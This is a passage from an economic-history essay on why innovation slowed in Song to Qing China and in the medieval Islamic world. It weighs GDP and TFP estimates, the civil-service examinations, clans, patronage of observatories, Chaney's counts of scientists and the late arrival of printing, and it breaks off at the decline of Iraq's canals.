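Income per head peaked around 1020 and had fallen by 28% a century later, while population grew about two and a half times. Most of this decline came before the Jurchens invaded, and it coincided with the expansion of the iron industry. Because living standards were falling, the Song efflorescence had ended by Goldstone's definition in the first half of the eleventh century, long before the conquest. The main doubt is about the area of farmland under the Song, which Broadberry and colleagues estimate with a margin of error of 15–25%. A typical error of that size would change GDP by nearly 14%, half the measured fall, so income per head probably fell, but by an uncertain amount.

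The figures are hard to reconcile with a population at bare subsistence. If subsistence took about $400 per person a year, as Maddison often assumed, then a third of output exceeded subsistence needs even in 1840, and nearly half did in 1400. These shares are very rough, but they are consistent with Lippit's view that a surplus existed.

The decline under the Qing is the best-documented part of the series. GDP per head fell by more than 40% between 1700 and 1840, and the margin of error for this period is under 5%. Grain yields rose by nearly a quarter between 1685 and 1812, but farmland per head fell much faster. It fell from about 9 mu (0.6 hectares) at its Song peak to about 3 mu by the late Qing, and much of that drop came under the Qing. The crowding that Elvin described was therefore at its worst more than five centuries after Wang Zhen wrote about the hemp machine.

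### Was China still innovating?

Broadberry and Zhai estimated TFP for China as a whole to find out whether innovation slowed. The table gives growth rates in per cent a year. The last column shows TFP growth recalculated assuming that skill per head stayed constant.

| Period | GDP per head | Farmland per head | TFP | TFP with constant skill per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980s–1120s | −0.09 | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.04 |
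| 1120s–1400s | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 1400s–1620s | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.18 | +0.03 |
| 1620s–1690s | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| 1690s–1840s | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

In the published estimates, TFP grew under the Northern Song, but population growth cancelled the benefit, and TFP then fell for most of the Ming and Qing. An inventive economy seems to have lost its inventiveness, but the Song and Ming results depend almost entirely on the number of book titles, used as a measure of skill.

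Broadberry and Zhai put the growth of skill at zero for the Northern Song. Population grew by 0.87% a year, so in their calculation skill per head falls at the same rate. With a weight of 20%, this lowers expected growth by about 0.17% a year. Incomes fell by less than that, and they attribute the difference to innovation. The loss of farmland per head accounts for only 0.03%. But the data on book titles begin in 1131, after the dynasty had lost the north. If skill per head had stayed constant, TFP would have fallen slightly. The coal-fired furnaces, ocean-going ships and new farm tools are better evidence of Song innovation than the TFP figure.

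Under the Ming the same measure has the opposite effect. The number of titles grew by 1.33% a year, which makes the population look much more skilled. Since incomes hardly rose despite this apparent gain in skill, the calculation shows a loss of efficiency. But more books do not necessarily mean better weavers or farmers. If skill per head is held constant, Ming TFP growth is close to zero. That fits Elvin's view that improvements only just kept pace with population, though at an income well above subsistence.

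The estimated fall in TFP under the Qing depends on the weight given to land, though not on book titles. Broadberry and Zhai use 20%, but Chinese rents were around half the crop and farming made up about two-thirds of the economy, which suggests that land's share was nearer a third. With that weight, and correspondingly less for labour, the published fall shrinks from 0.10% a year to about 0.05%. Crowding would then explain more of the fall in incomes, and any loss of efficiency would explain less. Some loss is still plausible, because grain markets in different parts of China became less connected under the Qing. This weakening of market ties is also hard to reconcile with Elvin's picture of a market so efficient that it discouraged invention.

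The seventeenth-century change of dynasty comes closest to testing the cheap-labour argument. War killed or displaced so many people that the population fell by around a quarter. With workers scarcer, machines and draught animals should have become more worthwhile, and TFP did rise. Broadberry and Zhai compare this with England after the Black Death, when more expensive labour encouraged clothmakers to use water-powered mills for fulling, the pounding that thickens woollen cloth. They name no such machine for China, and they give other reasons for the gain, including new territory and state loans for seed, tools and livestock. TFP stopped rising once the population recovered.

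None of these estimates can show whether Chinese spinning became more productive. Broadberry and colleagues had no continuous record of textile output, so they assumed that it grew in line with population. A machine that doubled the thread each spinner made would not affect the series. There are also no figures between 1120 and 1400, the period in which Wang Zhen was writing.

Wages would be better evidence, but Chinese wage records are patchy before the nineteenth century. Those that exist suggest that labour was not especially cheap until the eighteenth. Broadberry and colleagues cite earlier work by Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta, who found that a day's wage in the richest parts of China bought nearly as much grain as one in Britain or the Netherlands until the end of the seventeenth century. This does not settle the matter, because an owner deciding whether to buy a machine would compare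 wages with the price of metal and loans, not grain. But it makes cheap labour a better explanation for the eighteenth century, when English inventors were mechanising cotton spinning, than for the four centuries before it.

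## Examinations, clans and the state in China

Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who began publishing a many-volume history of Chinese science in 1954, asked why China had once been so far ahead of other civilisations and why it no longer was. In *The Needham Puzzle*, the economist Justin Yifu Lin (1995) rejects cheap labour as the reason Chinese invention slowed. He argues that people always want better and cheaper ways of making things, so the problem must have been the supply of inventions rather than the demand.

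### Invention by trial and error

Lin treats invention as a series of random draws. A farmer who sows or ploughs a little differently is trying out a new technique, which is usually worse than the old one and occasionally better. When it is better, others copy it. If each trial has a chance *p* of beating the best existing technique, the chance that at least one of *n* trials does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

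Suppose each trial has a one in 10,000 chance of producing an improvement. If farmers each make one trial a year, 1,000 farmers have about a 10% chance of at least one improvement that year, and 10,000 farmers have a 63% chance. Lin argues that most inventions before modern science came from ordinary work in this way, which favoured China because it had about twice Europe's population until around 1300.

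Each success makes the next one harder, because a new technique then has to improve on a better one. If the range of possible results stays fixed, the thousandth trial has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the best so far. On average, the first 1,000 trials produce about 7.5 improvements, counting the first trial as one, and the next 1,000 add only about 0.7. A country that has made twice as many trials as its neighbour is therefore, on average, less than one improvement ahead, which makes population a weaker advantage than Lin suggests.

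A burst of invention is more likely when the range of possible results changes. Lin identifies one such change in the migration from China's dry north to its wet south between the eighth and twelfth centuries. Farmers there switched from millet and wheat to rice, which could yield about three times as much, and they developed new tools, seeds and crop rotations to grow it. Once they had found the best of these, invention slowed. Kang Chao, whose figures Lin uses, counted 68 major farm tools that appeared in China between 221 BC and modern times. Of these, 35 date from 961–1279, or about 11 a century, and four from 1369–1644, fewer than two a century.

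Experiments speed up the search for better techniques, because one inventor in a laboratory can run as many trials in a year as thousands of farmers do in their lifetimes. But Lin points out that experiments alone would have given Europe a single burst of innovation, followed by a slowdown like China's. In his view, growth continued because science kept improving the range of results that trials could produce, which is close to Mokyr's argument about a widening epistemic base. The advantage then passed to countries that trained people in mathematics and experiment.

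### What the examinations rewarded

Lin blames the civil-service examinations for the shortage of such people in China. The Sui dynasty introduced the examinations around 600, and under the Song they became the main route into government, the most honoured career. Candidates memorised 431,286 characters of Confucian classics, which took about six years at 200 characters a day. They then read commentaries several times as long, as well as histories and literature. Those who passed were kept busy by official duties. In 1637 Song Yingxing, who had failed the highest examination several times, published a survey of Chinese technology. He predicted that ambitious scholars would toss it aside because it was no help in an official career.

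The fairness of the examinations probably drew even more talent away from science. In *Autocracy and Stagnation*, a ChinaTalk interview, the economist Yasheng Huang explains that examiners marked the first two rounds without knowing who had written the papers. He and Clair Yang found that family background had no detectable effect on the marks in those rounds. A clever boy from an ordinary family had a real chance of winning office, which gave him good reason to spend his youth studying the classics.

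The examinations were more than three centuries old when the Song dynasty began, so their existence cannot explain why its burst of invention ended. A later change in their content fits the timing better. According to Lin, the Song state university taught mathematics and astronomy, and the examinations required both. When China's Mongol rulers revived the examinations in 1313, after a gap of several decades, they dropped both subjects and limited the required reading to a set of Confucian texts. The Ming kept the narrower curriculum, and by their time many Song works on mathematics had disappeared or could no longer be understood. Lin mentions the change in curriculum only in a note, but his argument depends on it.

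Some of the best Chinese mathematics dates from the gap in the examinations, including a 1303 treatise in which Zhu Shijie solved equations with up to four unknowns. That fits Lin's theory, but Qin Jiushao had done comparable work in 1247, while the Song examinations were still running.

Most farmers and artisans never sat an examination, yet Lin himself credits them with most inventions before modern science. The examinations may help explain why China had no scientific revolution, but they are a poor explanation for why nobody adapted the hemp-spinning machine to cotton. Lin concedes that historians still dispute whether science contributed much to Britain's Industrial Revolution in the eighteenth century, and he is confident of its importance only from the mid-nineteenth century.

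Confucian learning was not always at odds with science. *Neo-Confucianism and the rise of science and technology in Medieval China* (Dong and Cheng, 2024) studies the Song movement whose doctrines later dominated the examinations. Dong and Cheng searched a large collection of Song Confucian writings for words associated with broad learning, scepticism and the search for the principles behind things. Prefectures where this outlook was stronger also produced more scientific and technical works. Prosperous places may have had more of both, so Dong and Cheng used the frequency of wars in the century before the Song to isolate the effect of Neo-Confucianism, and the link held. This method works only if the wars affected later science solely through Neo-Confucianism, which is hard to establish. In their account, the movement's influence on scholars shrank from the Ming onwards to commentary on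 the classics for examination candidates.

### Su Song's clock

Some Song techniques disappeared. The best-known example is the astronomical clock that the official Su Song built for the emperor at Kaifeng around 1090. It stood about 12 metres high. Water filled the scoops on a large wheel one at a time, and levers held the wheel still until each scoop was full, so it turned in equal steps. The wheel drove a sphere for observing the stars, a globe of the heavens and figures that announced the hours. The Jurchens carried the clock away after they took Kaifeng in 1127. Su Song had left a detailed, illustrated description, but the officials who tried to build a replacement in the south failed.

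Written instructions were not enough to preserve the knowledge of how to build Su Song's clock. It was a single instrument for the court, so few craftsmen can have learned to build or repair one. In Europe, cathedrals and towns began buying mechanical clocks in the fourteenth century, and so many craftsmen came to make them that the loss of one city would not have ended the craft. Conquerors removed Su Song's clock, but the small number of makers and customers better explains why nobody could replace it.

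### Clans and corporations

European towns, cathedrals and guilds were corporations in the medieval sense, lasting associations of unrelated people with a shared purpose and their own rules. China relied instead on clans, large groups of families with a common ancestor. In *Culture and Social Organizations in the Great Reversal*, Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini (2025) argue that corporations played a crucial part in the science and technology that led to the Industrial Revolution. They develop the argument in their book *Two Paths to Prosperity*.

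Clans and corporations both supplied local public goods, such as famine relief, schooling and religious services, which benefit a community but are too costly for one household. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), Mokyr says that around 800, China and Europe differed little in how they supplied these goods. The Catholic Church then banned marriage between cousins, in some places even fifth cousins. It objected to incest, but it also wanted to weaken rival powers and often inherited the property of people who died without heirs. As extended families declined, Europeans had to cooperate with people who weren't relatives. Chinese officials, meanwhile, gave clans more and more local tasks.

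The effect on knowledge would have depended largely on who taught whom, and what. Clans ran schools for their own boys and had good reason to prepare them for the examinations, since an official in the family could protect all its members. A university took students from many families and could outlive any teacher or patron. O'Brien (2018), in *Cosmographies for the Discovery, Development and Diffusion of Useful and Reliable Knowledge*, notes that medieval universities had compulsory introductory courses in natural philosophy, based on Aristotle, Ptolemy, Galen and other ancient authors. The Church regulated this teaching strictly and much of it was wrong, but the courses gave educated Europeans a common set of claims about nature that later scholars could dispute. Guilds could also spread practical skills between families, when masters took apprentices from outside their own.

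The timing fits reasonably well, because clans became more important from the Song into later dynasties. But the effects took centuries to appear in living standards. The economist Tyler Cowen, interviewing Mokyr, asked whether a medieval divergence could be the cause if western Europe overtook China only around 1700. Mokyr replied that he distrusts estimates of living standards and that a technology gap was becoming visible by the Renaissance.

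Northern Italy is harder for the theory to explain. It had universities, guilds and self-governing cities earlier than most of Europe, but its incomes still fell after 1450. Corporations were therefore not enough to sustain growth, though they may have been necessary.

Mokyr also argues that Europe's division into rival states made new ideas harder to suppress, while a unified China gave thinkers less incentive to innovate. Dong and Cheng object that this cannot explain why science flourished under the Song, a unified empire. The objection is only partly convincing, because the Song had powerful rivals on its borders and lost the north to one of them.

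### The early Ming command economy

The Ming government's policies may also have interrupted growth. In *The Chinese Market Economy, 1000–1500*, the historian William Guanglin Liu argues that around 1400 the court deliberately imposed a command economy, in which officials rather than markets direct work and goods. The first Ming emperor, who ruled from 1368 to 1398, took much of his revenue in grain and labour, tied households to hereditary occupations and banned private overseas trade. Liu finds that markets shrank and ordinary people's living standards fell sharply.

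Estimates of GDP per head neither confirm this nor rule it out, because the series has a gap between 1120 and 1400, when incomes could have risen and then fallen. Smaller markets would have reversed some Smithian growth and left inventors with fewer customers. But the controls did not last. During the sixteenth century officials collected more of their taxes in silver, and in 1567 the court legalised private overseas trade. Commerce revived, and invention should have revived with it if the command economy had been the main obstacle.

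### Counting Chinese inventions

Mokyr told Cowen that an unnamed person had gone through Needham's volumes and found almost no innovations after 1400. Huang and a group of Chinese academics, with some 40 research assistants, spent six years turning 27 volumes by Needham and his collaborators into a database of inventions. They also drew on a history by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (Jesus College, Cambridge, 2023), a summary of a lecture by Huang, puts the total at 10,350 inventions between the fifth century BC and the nineteenth century AD. Huang gave each invention equal weight and divided the totals by population.

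Huang's results show inventiveness declining long before 1400, with no sudden halt at that date. According to SCCEI's *Lessons of History* (2023), a Stanford research centre's account of another lecture, inventiveness peaked between the fourth century BC and the sixth century AD. It declined from the sixth century to the thirteenth, and again after that. Huang links the first decline to the examinations and the political and ideological unity they helped maintain. He admits that the Song challenges this thesis, but says the earlier period still ranks higher when major inventions are given more weight. Dong and Cheng cite a different study, by Jin and colleagues, in which science and technology advanced faster under the Northern Song than under other dynasties.

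Dividing by population may account for part of the disagreement. By Chao's figures, China had 59 million people in AD 2 and 121 million in 1109, so the Song needed about twice as many inventions as the Han dynasty to earn the same score. Because any number of people can use the same invention, the total is a better guide to technical progress. If the population was undercounted in the centuries before 580, when China was divided, the score for that period would also be too high. Huang's audience at Cambridge questioned both the population data and the equal weights.

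Any count based on Needham's volumes also reflects his interests. He wanted to show how much of the world's science and technology had come from China, so he had reason to look for Chinese firsts. As European technique advanced, a Chinese improvement was less likely to be a world first. The new crop varieties and fertilisers of the Qing would add little to a list of firsts, even though they helped farmers grow more food. The drop after 1400 is probably real, because Chao's separate count of farm tools also shows one, but a count based on Needham's volumes may well exaggerate it.

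### Did China fail?

Ming and Qing China had an active commercial economy. O'Brien describes families in the Yangzi Delta who grew grain and made coarse cotton and ramie cloth for local, regional and imperial markets. He surveys the California School, whose historians hold that the economies of China and Europe diverged much later than older accounts suggest. O'Brien is less sure that living standards were equal. He and Deng compared the food available to peasant families in the delta and to poor families in England in five years between 1650 and 1850. The English families may have been better off, and increasingly so, though O'Brien calls the evidence contestable. He also accepts the established view that the lead in science and technology had passed from east to west by 1492, if not earlier. Busy markets and better farming could therefore have coexisted with slower invention, as they do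 in Smithian growth.

Other scholars object to Needham's question. Hsia and Schäfer (2019), in *History of Science, Technology, and Medicine*, report that historians of science are divided between those who still pursue it and those who reject its counterfactual reasoning. Asking why China failed also treats Europe's path as the normal one. Mokyr says that he and his co-authors do not think China failed, because the Chinese wanted stability and internal peace above all. That may be true of emperors and officials, but it is less persuasive as a description of the farmers and weavers who lived through the fall in incomes after 1700.

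If sustained growth was the exception, an explanation has to identify something that Europe had and other civilisations lacked. The examinations are a weak explanation by this standard, because India and the Islamic world had no comparable system for choosing officials and still did not have an industrial revolution of their own. The argument about corporations is stronger, since Mokyr maintains that they were largely missing from India and the Muslim Middle East as well as from China.

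## Science and its patrons in the medieval Islamic world

From the eighth century to the fourteenth, scientists in the Islamic world probably did the most advanced work anywhere. They relied mainly on the patronage of rulers and rich people, who could withdraw it at will, and had no self-governing universities to employ them. Historians disagree about whether scientific work declined before 1500 and how much religious leaders contributed to any decline.

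### Translators and court scientists

For about a century after 750, the Abbasid caliphs paid scholars to translate into Arabic every scientific text they could find, mostly from Greek. According to *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (Chaney, 2016), rulers funded science partly for prestige and partly because they wanted the services of physicians, astrologers and mathematicians.

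Government officials had their own reasons to support science. Algebra and trigonometry helped with their work, and scientific knowledge helped them win posts. Lucas (2024), in *Re-Evaluating the Development of the Islamic Sciences*, summarises the historian George Saliba's theory that the translations arose from competition for these jobs. The caliph Abd al-Malik, who ruled from 685 to 705, brought Arabs into an administration that non-Arabs had dominated. In Saliba's account, the non-Arab officials then translated more advanced works so that they or their children could win back the top positions.

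Rich families were also patrons. The Banu Musa, three brothers at the Baghdad court, reportedly spent 500 gold dinars a month on full-time translators. One was Hunayn ibn Ishaq, a Christian who translated much of the Greek medical writer Galen and became physician to the caliph al-Mutawakkil. According to a later medieval account, the Banu Musa turned al-Mutawakkil against the philosopher al-Kindi, and the caliph had al-Kindi beaten and let the brothers take his library.

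Medieval writers say little about the House of Wisdom in Baghdad. The historian Dimitri Gutas concluded that it was a palace library on a Persian model, and found no evidence that anyone translated Greek works there, although popular histories often describe it as an academy where the caliph al-Ma'mun's scholars did the translating. Some astronomers and mathematicians were connected with it under al-Ma'mun, including al-Khwarizmi, whose book gave algebra its name, but nobody knows what they did there.

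### Three observatories

Astronomers needed large instruments and a long time to use them. Saturn takes more than 29 years to complete its orbit, so a full set of planetary observations took about 30 years. Few patrons paid for that long. Muslim Heritage's *Observatories in Islam* explains that people thought of an observatory as a temporary project, and that al-Ma'mun's observatories did not outlive him. An observatory Sultan Malikshah founded at Isfahan in 1075 closed soon after he died in 1092.

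The observatory at Maragha, in north-western Iran, lasted longer. It was founded by Hulegu, the Mongol ruler whose army had sacked Baghdad in 1258. The astronomer Nasir al-Din al-Tusi asked him for substantial funding, according to Iran Gazetteer's *Maragha Observatory*, and work began in 1259. Hulegu wanted better astrological predictions. Tusi reportedly told him that the observations would take 30 years, but Hulegu gave him 12. Tusi also controlled the income from religious endowments and spent part of it on the observatory, which helps explain why work continued after Hulegu died in 1265.

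Tusi's team produced a set of astronomical tables and new models of how the planets move. Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer whose system they had inherited, had made some circles turn at a steady rate around a point that was not their centre. Many astronomers thought this physically impossible. One of Tusi's solutions combines two steady rotations in opposite directions. If each arm has length *r* and has turned through an angle θ, the position of the end point is

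*x* = *r* cos θ + *r* cos(−θ) = 2*r* cos θ

*y* = *r* sin θ + *r* sin(−θ) = 0

The point moves back and forth along a straight line, although both arms only turn in circles. Astronomers could use this motion to vary a planet's distance without Ptolemy's off-centre point. Copernicus used the same device in 1543.

Abdalla (2007), in *Ibn Khaldūn on the Fate of Islamic Science after the 11th Century*, reports an estimate that the Maragha observatory operated until about 1304. Hardly any reliable accounts of its activities survive from about 1280 onwards, according to Muslim Heritage's *The Observational Instruments at the Maragha Observatory after AD 1300*.

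The patron at Samarkand was himself an astronomer. Ulugh Beg, a grandson of the conqueror Timur, governed the city and founded an observatory there between 1408 and 1424, according to *Observatories in History of Islam*. Its main instrument was a stone arc with a radius of about 40 metres, partly below ground. His astronomers used it to prepare tables that included the positions of 1,018 stars. In 1449 Ulugh Beg's son had him killed, and the observatory soon fell out of use. Ali Qushji, one of its leading astronomers, later found a new patron, the Ottoman sultan in Istanbul.

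A century later another Ottoman sultan, Murad III, paid the astronomer Taqi al-Din to build an observatory in Istanbul and correct Ulugh Beg's tables. The observatory lasted only from 1575 to 1580. Daily Sabah (2015) reports that the chief mufti, the empire's senior religious authority, supposedly wrote to Murad about rumours that the observatory was unlucky and had caused a plague. Murad closed the observatory, and his chief admiral demolished it. Court politics may have mattered as much as religion, because an assassin had killed the grand vizier Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, one of Taqi al-Din's supporters, a few months earlier.

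European astronomers depended on patrons too. In 1576 the king of Denmark gave Tycho Brahe an island and an income for an observatory. The next king cut the income, Tycho left in 1597, and the observatory was demolished soon after he died in 1601. But Tycho had taken his records to a new patron in Prague, where Johannes Kepler used them to show that planets move in ellipses. Astronomers in Istanbul were likewise still using and correcting Ulugh Beg's tables after his death. Insecure patronage interrupted research in both regions, so it cannot by itself explain why European astronomy pulled ahead.

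### Counting scientists

From the eleventh century, a growing share of the money for scholarship went to madrasas, colleges that mainly taught Islamic law. Founders supported them through the *waqf*, a permanent endowment whose purposes could not conflict with Islam, as judged by religious scholars. This was part of a wider change that historians call the Sunni Revival, in which religious leaders gained power and secular officials lost it.

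The economist Eric Chaney has tried to measure what this did to science. A later version of his study, also called *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (Chaney 2023), combines an international library database with 31 historical biographical dictionaries and a Spanish database of scholars from Islamic Iberia. It covers 31,888 authors who died between 800 and 1500, which he estimates is about 40% of all authors working in the Islamic world. He classed authors as scientists by searching their descriptions for particular words. The table gives his estimates, with the number of scientists calculated from their share of all authors.

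| Date of death | Scientists, % of authors | Number of scientists | Madrasa affiliation, % of authors | Secular officials, % of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–999 | 3.9 | 321 (two centuries) | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 1000–1099 | 3.1 | 201 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| 1100–1199 | 2.8 | 148 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 1200–1299 | 3.0 | 161 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1300–1399 | 2.3 | 85 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 1400–1499 | 1.7 | 47 | 7.2 | 0.6 |

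The share of scientists fell by more than half. Chaney argues that religious leaders used their new power to make science less rewarding, because people trained to reason for themselves were more likely to question religious authority. He does not think Islam itself was hostile to science, since it had coexisted with the rise of science.

Chaney also compared regions, since madrasas spread from east to west, reaching Tunis in 1249 and Islamic Iberia only in 1349. In the east, which here includes Egypt, the share of scientists was already lower in the eleventh century. In the west, it did not fall by a statistically significant amount until the fifteenth. The difference between the regions is significant only at the 10% level, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. In another test, Chaney lined up 80 cities by the date of their first madrasa and found no significant decline before that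 date but a significant one after it.

The timing fits less well within the east. Scientists were 5.0% of authors there before 1000, 3.5% in the eleventh century, 3.7% in the thirteenth and 2.2% in the fifteenth. The first drop came when fewer than 1% of eastern authors had a recorded link to a madrasa. Chaney suggests that religious leaders gained power before they had built and staffed many madrasas. More than half of the total fall came after 1300, so the Mongol conquests could have contributed to it, as Chaney accepts, but they cannot have started it. The western fall is also hard to attribute to madrasas. Few western authors had links to them even in the fifteenth century, and by then Christian kingdoms had conquered most of Islamic Iberia.

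### Counting books

Chaney's 2016 version counted books instead of authors. He took every book in Harvard's libraries by an author with an Islamic-sounding name and used the subject labels to identify works of science. Science's share of these books fell from about 10% for authors who died between 800 and 1100 to 5% in the twelfth century and 2% by the eighteenth. A statistical test dated the break in the trend to 1048, with a 95% confidence interval from 966 to 1149.

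Western librarians might have collected early Islamic science and ignored later work. Chaney calculated that Harvard would have to overrepresent early science by a factor of about two and a half to explain the whole fall. He also used a bibliography by Katip Çelebi, a seventeenth-century Ottoman scholar, which lists about 15,000 books, including many that no longer exist. It generally omits subjects but records which works were commentaries on earlier books. In the 2023 version of Chaney's paper, commentaries rise from under 10% of works before 1000 to over 30% in the fifteenth century, which he takes as a sign of less original thought. But commentaries could contain original ideas. Ibn al-Nafis, a thirteenth-century physician, used one on Avicenna to describe how blood passes from the heart through the lungs.

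In *Arabic Science in Decline* (2022), a Chicago master's thesis, Richard Solomon counted 17,262 manuscript titles from the catalogues of more than 2,500 libraries, using the subjects librarians had already assigned. Science made up about 13% of titles before 1000, 18% in the eleventh century and 7% in the twelfth, and it never regained its early share.

Solomon's estimates work out at about 2.3 surviving scientific titles a year for authors who died in the eleventh century. The figure fell to 0.5 in the twelfth century and recovered to 2.3 by the sixteenth. Religious titles rose from about 4 a year in the eleventh century to more than 17 in the sixteenth, so science's share was much lower by then even though as many scientific titles survive. However, older manuscripts have had longer to burn, rot or go missing, so more scientific titles may have been written in the eleventh century than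 in the sixteenth.

Solomon's dates depend heavily on a few writers. He found breaks in science's share at 1039 and 1184, the first close to Chaney's 1048. Both men dated books by the author's death, and three of the most productive scientific writers, Avicenna, Ibn al-Haytham and al-Biruni, died between 1037 and about 1050. Some of the apparent eleventh-century break may therefore reflect only their deaths.

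Solomon also found no delay in the west, where science's share fell further than in the east during the twelfth century, long before madrasas arrived. He placed authors by the town in their names, usually a birthplace, whereas Chaney's 2023 version used the place of death. Scholars travelled widely, so the two methods can put the same person in different regions. Because of this disagreement, the spread from east to west is the least secure of Chaney's main findings.

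### The case against decline

Saliba and other historians of science point out that some of the best astronomy came after 1100. Ibn al-Shatir, who died in 1375, was the official timekeeper at the great mosque in Damascus. In 1957 the historian Victor Roberts showed that Ibn al-Shatir's model of the moon was the same as Copernicus's except for trivial differences in the numbers. Copernicus also used Ibn al-Shatir's model of Mercury, but at first misdescribed how it worked. The historian Noel Swerdlow took the mistake as evidence that Copernicus had copied the model.

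Lucas concludes from such cases that neither the quality nor the quantity of research fell after about 1100. The cases are good evidence about quality, but they cannot show that the quantity held steady, because Lucas does not count scientists or books. Aydin Sayili, a historian of Islamic observatories, defined decline as a fall in how often original work appeared. Under that definition, as Abdalla reports, first-rate scientists could still appear, but less often. For example, the 47 scientists in Chaney's fifteenth-century sample could include several great ones.

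Scientific activity also moved between regions. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun wrote in 1377 that science had almost disappeared from Spain and the Maghreb and had left Baghdad and Basra, but was thriving in Cairo. He connected science with large, prosperous cities. A count from one region can therefore show a collapse while science is growing in another, though Chaney and Solomon both find a lower share across the Islamic world as a whole.

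Older histories often blamed al-Ghazali, a theologian who died in 1111 and attacked Aristotle's followers in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*. Lucas replies that al-Ghazali supported logic and mathematical proof, and attacked philosophical claims about God and the universe. That is right about the book, but al-Ghazali did want to limit who studied science. Chaney quotes him warning that people impressed by mathematics might also trust philosophers on religion, and that those of weak faith should avoid mathematics as a boy should avoid a riverbank. Still, Tusi and Ibn al-Shatir worked long after his death, and no one has shown that his book made patrons withdraw their money.

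Ahmad Dallal, another historian of Islamic science, questions whether religion drove the change at all. He argues that Muslim scholars generally treated science and religion as separate kinds of knowledge. He also regards the spread of Sufism, or Islamic mysticism, as a symptom of science's decline rather than its cause. Chaney's data can't be used to determine which it was, because the share of Sufi authors rose during roughly the same centuries that the share of scientists fell.

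### Suppression or a change in funding

Scientists did at times lose their books, posts or freedom, as we would expect if religious leaders suppressed science. In 1195 the ruler of Islamic Spain and Morocco banished the philosopher Averroes and had his books burned, possibly because he needed the support of religious jurists for a war against Christian kingdoms. Solomon nevertheless concludes that religious scholarship overshadowed science without stifling it, since scientific titles continued to appear.

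A change in funding would instead lead ambitious students to train in law, where the salaries were, and scientists to take religious jobs. Chaney's figures fit this well. Secular officials nearly disappear from his sample, and the share of scientists who were also religious authorities rises from about 7% before the Revival to about 60% in the fifteenth century. Their science often served religious purposes, such as setting prayer times, finding the direction of Mecca and dividing inheritances.

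These figures cannot separate the two explanations, partly because the same people controlled both the rules and the money. A religious judge who kept astronomy out of an endowed college restricted science by deciding what the endowment would fund. Chaney's argument is mostly about such incentives, so it does not depend on much outright persecution. To tell the explanations apart, historians would need endowment deeds and salary records from many cities. They could then check whether science declined where religious leaders were powerful but rulers still paid for it.

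The observatories provide a small test of this sort. Maragha and Samarkand both flourished after the Sunni Revival, when a ruler wanted astronomy and could pay for it. At Samarkand, Ulugh Beg also had mathematics and astronomy taught in his madrasa. Religious opposition is reported in only one of the three closures, at Istanbul, and the evidence there is a letter that the mufti may not have written. Three cases are too few to rule out a wider effect, but they suggest that particular projects ended because they lost their patrons more than because of religious suppression.

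### Late printing in Arabic script

Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by about 1450. Ottoman Jews were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, but Muslims there had no press for Arabic script until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened one in the 1720s. When he asked for permission, he argued that Muslims had been short of books ever since the Mongols and the Spanish destroyed so many of them. His press issued only 17 works before it closed in the 1740s.

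The economist Jared Rubin blames the delay in Ottoman printing on politics. Sultans relied on religious scholars to make their rule legitimate, and printing threatened those scholars' control of knowledge. There is little evidence for the sultans' bans of 1485 and 1515 that historians often mention. In 1588 Murad III, who had closed the Istanbul observatory, allowed European merchants to sell printed Arabic books in his empire. Weak demand and the cost of casting type for joined letters may also have discouraged printers.

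Without printing, a scientific work could easily disappear. Suppose each copy of a book has a 1% chance of surviving for 500 years. A work with five handwritten copies has about a 5% chance of leaving at least one, while a work with 500 printed copies has a chance of over 99%. The real advantage of printing was smaller than this suggests, because one fire or invasion could destroy many copies at once. Only about half of Averroes's 38 commentaries survive in Arabic. The others exist only in Hebrew or Latin translation.

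Fewer copies also meant fewer people could check a result or build on it. But the late adoption of printing cannot have started a decline that began before Gutenberg, when European scholars also relied on handwritten books. Printing was also not enough to prevent a stall, since Song China printed books from carved wooden blocks and its innovation still stalled.

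## Fiscal collapse, conquest and plague in Iraq and Egypt

The caliphs who paid Baghdad's translators and astronomers got much of their money from the farms of southern Iraq. Those farms failed in the second half of the ninth century, almost 400 years before the Mongols sacked Baghdad and nearly 500 before the Black Death reached Egypt. Conquest and plague did serious damage, but income per head in Iraq and Egypt had peaked centuries earlier.

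### Canals and taxes in southern Iraq

Southern Iraq, known in the Middle Ages as the Sawad, is a desert plain between and around the Tigris and Euphrates. With irrigation, it was the most productive land in the Islamic world, according to *Feeding of the Five Hundred Thousand* (Kennedy 2011). Five great canals carried water from the Euphrates to the Tigris, a sixth ran into the southern marshes, and the Nahrawan canal watered the land east of the Tigris. The Sasanian dynasty of Persia had perfected this system before the Arabs conquered Iraq in the 630s. In Persia, landowners could dig their own underground water channels, but Iraq's canals were too large for any village to maintain. The caliph's irrigation ministry employed engineers, surveyors and labourers to dredge silt and repair flood damage.

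The land tax paid for this work. Under the caliph Harun al-Rashid (786–809), it took half of the main field crops. Campopiano (2017) points out that the state relied mainly on this tax, so its finances depended on the canals. Around 820, the Sawad paid about 109 million dirhams (silver coins) a year.

Economic historians have used river flows and crop yields to estimate how many people the plain supported. The rivers could water 3 million hectares of winter grain. One worker could reap three hectares in a harvest season, so the crop needed a million harvesters, or about 4 million people including their families. They needed only a little over a third of net farm output to live on. Taxes and rents took the rest, which could support another 1.8 million people in towns and the army. The total of 5.8 million is well within the 2.5 to 9.1 million range of other estimates, but it assumes that farmers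 used all the water the rivers could supply.

### How political conflict ruined the canals

Harun's sons fought a civil war soon after his death, and a year-long siege of Baghdad wrecked irrigation in a nearby province. The caliphate recovered, but in the 830s the caliph al-Mu'tasim built up an army of Turkish slave soldiers, whose generals became powerful at court. After assassins killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, these generals and rival princes set up and removed four caliphs in nine years.

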